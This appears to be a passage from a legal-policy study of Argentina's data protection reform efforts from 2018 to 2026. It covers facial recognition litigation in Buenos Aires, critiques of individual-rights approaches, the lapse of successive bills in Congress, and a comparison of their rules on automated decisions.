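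At the end of 2019, ADC challenged the city's facial recognition system before the city's highest court, as ADC's *Anuario 2019* (2020) recounts. In October 2020, while Bertoni was still in office, Human Rights Watch called on the city to stop using live facial recognition to identify children accused of crimes. It said no other country used the technology on minors, according to MercoPress' *Controversy in Buenos Aires City over live facial recognition to identify minors* (2020). The AAIP could take only limited action because the city has its own data protection law, which the city's ombudsman oversees.

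In 2023 a city appeals court declared the use of the system unconstitutional because it lacked adequate safeguards and could lead to wrongful arrests. The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, a digital rights group, had brought the case with other organisations. The system was still out of use at the end of 2025, but Clarín reported others in operation in Tigre and Salta and new projects in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes.

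### The objection from collective harm

Bertoni's approach starts with a person whose data someone has processed. In July 2020 Martin Tisné, managing director of the philanthropic organisation Luminate, argued in *La Delusión de los Datos* that this is the wrong place to start. He was criticising data protection law in general, with the GDPR as his main example, and did not discuss Bertoni. Tisné compared data to carbon dioxide. He argued that other people's data affect us more than our own, just as smoke from a factory on another continent affects a person far more than that person's own emissions do. Someone who refuses to use Facebook gains little protection, because companies can draw conclusions about them from everyone around them who does use it.

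Tisné accepted that the law deals fairly well with purely individual harm, such as an employer rejecting a candidate because of data about her age. He was more concerned about harm by inference. Researchers had used photographs from a dating site to build software that they said could detect sexual orientation from faces, and it could harm people who had never uploaded a photograph. He also described harm by optimisation, in which a system works towards its goal at the expense of others. YouTube's software had learned that viewers are attracted to more extreme versions of what they are watching. This can lead them from videos of political meetings to conspiracy theories, and can affect people who never use the site.

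This objection applies to Criterion 2. Suppose a lender's software refuses an applicant because people from her district often fail to repay. She can ask for an explanation and learn that her address counted against her, but she cannot find out how many of her neighbours were also refused, since each of them would have to ask separately. She also cannot find out whether the district serves as a substitute for ethnic origin. The criterion helps even less with YouTube's recommendations, because a viewer would struggle to identify a single decision that had harmed them significantly.

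Data protection law does not cover some systems. A city could use counts of past crimes on each block to decide where to send police patrols. This would affect residents without processing data about any identifiable person. Criterion 3 of Bertoni's resolution confirms this limit, because it does not treat people as identifiable if identifying them would take disproportionate or unworkable effort. Tisné therefore wanted laws that restrict automation whether or not it uses personal data.

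Bertoni's best reply comes from a 2019 article on the pending bill, which he wrote with Sofía Domínguez Barandica, a legal adviser at the AAIP. It appeared in the *Revista Uruguaya de Protección de Datos Personales*, the journal of Uruguay's data protection regulator, the URCDP. Bertoni and Domínguez Barandica pointed to the bill's rules on accountability, impact assessments and heavier penalties, none of which depends on a victim noticing the harm and complaining. An assessment of the lender's software could reveal its effect on the whole district before the lender refused anyone. Tisné also wanted impact assessments before deployment and effective sanctions, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. He went further than the bill, though, by asking for the assessments to be public and for citizens to have a say in them.

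The reply works for harm from inferences when a company processes personal data on a large scale, but it does not help with the patrol software. Tisné's suggestion of using discrimination and administrative law is more promising there. He pointed to a French statute on algorithms in public administration. It gives people the data behind a decision, the weight of each factor and the algorithm's part in the outcome, even when an official makes the final decision.

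The reply also depends on duties that existed only in the bill. Bertoni and Domínguez Barandica's list of the bill's principal changes includes consent, international transfers and fines, but not the right to object to automated decisions, so they did not present the bill mainly as a response to algorithms.

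## The bill in Congress and the bills that followed, 2018 to 2026

The Senate received the bill on 20 September 2018 and sent it to two committees, Constitutional Affairs and Rights and Guarantees. Parliamentary advisers told the communications researcher Bernadette Califano that when a bill goes to only two committees, the executive usually wants it to move quickly (*Análisis del proceso de debate de iniciativas legales sobre protección de datos*, 2021). According to press reports, debate was expected to begin within weeks. In early October, legal experts expected lawmakers to act by mid-2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Eyes Data Privacy Law Update That Tracks EU Rules* (2018).

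Neither committee ever put the bill on its agenda. Debate seemed likelier to start in Rights and Guarantees, chaired by Inés Brizuela, a senator from Macri's coalition. But her committee met on its own only once more in 2018, and twice in 2019, when its one substantive topic was a draft consumer protection law. Constitutional Affairs, under the Peronist senator Dalmacio Mera, held four meetings of its own in 2019 and took part in nine joint meetings between September 2018 and the end of 2019, none of them about data protection. In September 2019, a year after the bill arrived, Bertoni wrote that it was still in Congress.

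By then the 2018 bill had less than six months left. Under Law 13,640, reproduced in the Dirección de Información Parlamentaria's *Normas para la tramitación de asuntos a consideración del Congreso Nacional*, a bill lapses unless one chamber passes it in the parliamentary year in which it arrives or the next. If one chamber passes it, the bill gets another year. Parliamentary years begin on 1 March, so the 2018 bill lapsed on 29 February 2020. This explains why Califano dates the loss of parliamentary status to February 2020, while the lawyers Rosati and Beccar Varela, in *Argentina*, date it to March.

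### Why the Senate did not debate it

Califano points to the 2019 elections, when the parties concentrated on candidates and alliances and the Senate sat only a few times that year, generally at the executive's request. Macri lost the August primaries by almost 16 points and the October election to Alberto Fernández, who took office on 10 December, less than three months before the bill was due to lapse.

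The events are well documented, but their link to the bill is an inference, since Califano cites no senator who explained why the committees ignored it. The elections also do not explain the committees' inaction in the last months of 2018, when Constitutional Affairs was meeting on other subjects. A more likely explanation is that the government never treated the bill as urgent. On 1 March 2017 Macri told Congress that he would send it that year, so that more technology companies would set up in Argentina, but he sent it a year and a half later. Staff at the AAIP told Califano that the executive had held the text and apparently asked for another round of advice. If Macri had sent the bill in 2017, Congress would have had all of 2018, a year without national elections, to consider it.

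Califano writes mainly about the bill's conflict with freedom of expression, and she identifies three disputes over the 2017 draft. The first concerned the media. The draft protected only journalists' sources, and internet industry groups and Privacy International asked for broader protection. Article 3 of the final bill also exempted data processing by media outlets exercising freedom of expression.

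The second dispute was about the right to have data erased, often called the "right to be forgotten" when it applies to online content. The draft barred erasure when someone needed the data to exercise freedom of expression or information. Business groups welcomed this and wanted a court notice before any such removal. Oscar Puccinelli, a lawyer and professor, objected that anyone could refuse to erase data by claiming to need it to express or inform themselves. The drafters kept the broad exception. Puccinelli told Califano that officials with a background in free expression or access to information tend to resist the right to be forgotten, and he saw Bertoni's influence here. This is one participant's opinion, but it fits Bertoni's career.

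The third dispute was over penalties. The draft would have let the authority order the blocking of personal data online, including links to it. Industry groups said that only a judge should restrict content, and ADC wanted an explicit ban on taking down protected expression. The drafters added a sentence barring any penalty that affected freedom of expression or information.

The government had therefore accepted many of the objections about free expression before the bill reached the Senate, so such objections are unlikely to have stopped it there. Califano, by contrast, argues that the drafters mostly heard from business and left out bodies such as the data protection centre of the Buenos Aires city ombudsman, which receives many requests to remove online data. The Senate also did not send the bill to its committee on media and freedom of expression, which had received other bills on the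 right to be forgotten. CELE, the research centre that Bertoni founded, published the study despite its criticism of his consultation.

Califano also questions the scale of that consultation. The directorate counted more than thirty meetings, but she found only two main ones, in Buenos Aires and Rosario. She also found only 36 posts on the online platform, most of them by moderators and the directorate's own staff. Academics and civil society groups on the official list of contributors told her that they had attended one general information meeting and that nobody had asked for their formal opinion. The public had less than four weeks to comment on the draft in February 2017, and ten of the twelve organisations that commented were companies or business associations.

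Fundación Vía Libre, an Argentine digital rights group, stayed out of the second round. It told Califano that it was saving its effort for the debate in Congress because earlier government consultations had been frustrating. That debate never took place. The thin consultation may have left the bill with few outside supporters willing to press the Senate, though this too is conjecture.

### Bertoni's resignation and the vacancy

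Bertoni resigned on 19 October 2020, effective 1 January 2021, about twenty months before his term was due to end. President Fernández's government accepted the resignation in December by Decree 1012. A draft declaration in the Cámara de Diputados (2021) gives these dates but no reason for his departure.

In February 2021 the chief of cabinet nominated Gustavo Fuertes, a lawyer who had worked in public administration since 1988. ADC objected that he had no significant experience in data protection. His record was in consumer protection, and he had run the Province of Buenos Aires's do-not-call register. ADC argued that this prepared him for only a small part of the job, which also covered biometric identification, police use of data and automated decisions. It added that the government had declared him suitable without giving reasons.

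According to the draft declaration, everyone who spoke at the public hearing on 23 March opposed the appointment. The executive then had seven days by law to appoint Fuertes or propose someone else, and did neither. The declaration was a complaint about the delay, so its account is partisan, but the missed deadline is easy to check. Meanwhile Eduardo Cimato, an AAIP official, ran the agency under an internal rule it had issued under Bertoni in 2018 to cover a director's temporary absence.

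The vacancy lasted more than fourteen months. On 9 March 2022, after a hearing in February, Fernández appointed Beatriz de Anchorena for five years. The decree in the Boletín Oficial also accepted her resignation as an undersecretary in the office of the chief of cabinet, within which the AAIP operates. Her appointment followed the legal procedure, but critics already thought the agency was too close to that office.

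### The second attempt, 2020 to 2023

Different parties introduced three bills in 2020 that drew on the 2018 text, according to Rosati and Beccar Varela. Under Law 13,640, all three lapsed on 28 February 2022, nine days before de Anchorena's appointment.

The AAIP then started again, holding eleven discussions with different sectors. It presented a draft on 30 August 2022 and accepted comments from 12 September until an extended deadline of 11 October. In its message accompanying the new bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley de Protección de los Datos Personales* (2023), the government counted 173 contributions from 123 participants and said it had revised 43 of the draft's 76 articles. These figures suggest a wider consultation than in 2017, although they do not show who persuaded the drafters. The government named the 2018 bill among its sources, along with the GDPR, Convention 108+ and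 the laws of Brazil and Ecuador.

The executive sent the bill to Congress in June 2023, while Agustín Rossi was Fernández's chief of cabinet. It fixed several weaknesses of the 2018 text. It would have let people stop any use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling. It would also have let the ombudsman and associations bring collective habeas data cases, as ADC had asked in 2017. Fines could have reached 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 10 billion pesos, which Rosati and Beccar Varela put at about $41 million.

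This bill lapsed too, but sources differ on when. Marval's *New Bill to Replace the Data Protection Law* (2026) places the loss of parliamentary status "earlier this year", in 2026. Law 13,640 implies 28 February 2025, because the bill arrived in the parliamentary year that began in March 2023. The 2026 date would be right only if one chamber had passed the bill, and Rossi mentions no such vote in his account, so the 2025 date is much more likely.

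### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Deputies soon revived the text in bill 1948-D-2025, the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025), which follows the 2023 version closely but adds some protections. For example, a company could not refuse someone a product, or charge them a different price, because they objected to data processing that the product did not need. The company would also have to tell people, before collecting their data, whether it made automated or semi-automated decisions.

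Silvana Giudici and seven other deputies proposed amending Law 25,326 instead of replacing it. Their bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Transparencia Algorítmica* (2025), would add a right to human review, independent audits of algorithms and a duty to explain automated processing when asking for consent. It expressly counts limits on access to credit as a significant consequence. In their reasons, the deputies cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a system that used racial profiles led to false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of families.

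On 16 July 2026 Rossi, by now a deputy, reintroduced the 2023 bill as 3397-D-2026. In the reasons he filed with the Cámara de Diputados (2026), he said he was reproducing its articles and argued that generative AI, facial recognition in public places and the management of workers by algorithm had made reform more urgent. He also argued that the text had anticipated these changes through its rules on automated decisions, impact assessments and technological neutrality, which is only partly convincing. Those rules would cover software that dismisses a delivery rider, but they do not directly settle whether a company may train a model on people's public posts.

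A rival bill by the deputy Martín Yeza, the Cámara de Diputados' *Modificación de la Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), would treat training on publicly accessible personal data as a legitimate interest, provided that the company excludes most sensitive data, takes security measures and lets people opt out. An opt-out would take effect only from the next training cycle. Yeza cites South Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore as models and warns that stricter rules could drive innovation abroad. His bill appears to be 1751-D-2026, which deputies received on 22 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Argentina* (2026).

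Deputies have filed other proposals in 2026, including one to regulate AI systems by amending Law 25,326. Digital Policy Alert (2026) listed bill 1751-D-2026 as under deliberation in June and Rossi's bill as under deliberation in August. Each will lapse at the end of February 2028 unless a chamber passes it first. As of December 2026, Law 25,326 remains in force.

### Automated decisions in the later bills

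Article 31 of Rossi's bill is the same as Article 31 of the 2023 bill. It goes much further than Article 32 of the 2018 bill. Article 19 of Yeza's bill is in some ways weaker than either.

| | 2018 bill, Article 32 | 2023 bill and Rossi's, Article 31 | Yeza's bill, Article 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated | Solely or partly automated; "partly" means without meaningful human involvement | Solely automated |
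| Effects that count | Harmful legal effects, or a significant negative effect | Harmful legal effects, any negative effect, or a discriminatory effect | Legal effects or relevant impacts |
| Main right | To object | Not to be subject to the decision | To request a review |
| Exceptions | Contract, authorisation by law, express consent | None in the article | Contract, authorisation by applicable rules, disproportionate effect on the service or the controller's interests |
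| Human review | Not mentioned | Guaranteed on request | One measure that the controller may choose |
| Explanation | The logic applied, through an access request, with an exception for intellectual property | The criteria and procedures used, subject to trade secrets | "General information" |

Under the 2023 text, the woman whose loan application a lender's software refuses could give her view, contest the result and demand that a person review the decision. The 2018 bill guaranteed none of these rights. The 2023 rule would apply even if an employee had clicked "confirm" on the software's refusal.

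The 2023 article also deals better with secrecy, because the AAIP could audit the lender's software for discrimination, errors and bias if the lender relied on a trade secret to withhold an explanation. The applicant might still learn little, since the audit would inform the agency and not necessarily her. The separate right of access in Article 27 also keeps the 2018 bill's exception for the controller's intellectual property.

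Article 31 has a drafting flaw, though. Its first paragraph, read alone, seems to let people refuse any harmful automated decision, with no exception for contracts or consent. The following paragraphs let people contest such decisions and have them reviewed, which assumes that controllers may make them. This is probably because the drafters combined two models. The wording on review, trade secrets and audits closely follows Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, while the right in the first paragraph and the minimum safeguards come from the GDPR, without its exceptions. A court would have to decide whether a bank could refuse loans automatically if it offered review afterwards.

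Yeza's bill would require the lender only to consider the applicant's request and take "reasonable measures", which might not include human review. The lender could avoid even that duty by arguing that automatic scoring was necessary for its contracts. But the bill's Article 9 allows inferred data, such as a credit score, to have legal or significant effects only if a human reviews them. The two articles conflict, so the applicant's protection would depend on which one prevailed.

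### The rules that apply meanwhile

For now, Article 20 of Law 25,326 limits automated decisions by courts and public bodies, and Resolution 4/2019 gives people a right to an explanation from both public and private controllers. Congress added an international commitment in 2022 by approving Convention 108+. The government had sent Congress the bill to approve it in June 2020, and the usual deadline for passing bills did not apply because Law 13,640 exempts treaties.

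On 15 January 2024 the European Commission confirmed that Argentina and ten other countries and territories still provided adequate protection for personal data transferred from the EU. It said the 2017 decree that made the AAIP responsible for data protection had strengthened the authority's independence, and it noted the binding rules Argentina had issued to interpret the law. The Commission recommended that Argentina write these protections into legislation, and saw the 2023 bill as an opportunity to do so. But the renewal weakened the most practical argument for reform, because Argentina had kept its status without replacing the old law.

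In September 2024 the AAIP published a guide for public and private bodies on transparency and data protection for responsible AI. It recommends building both into every stage of a system's life, from design to use. The guide is advisory, so a lender that ignores it can be penalized only for breaking Law 25,326 or the agency's binding rules.
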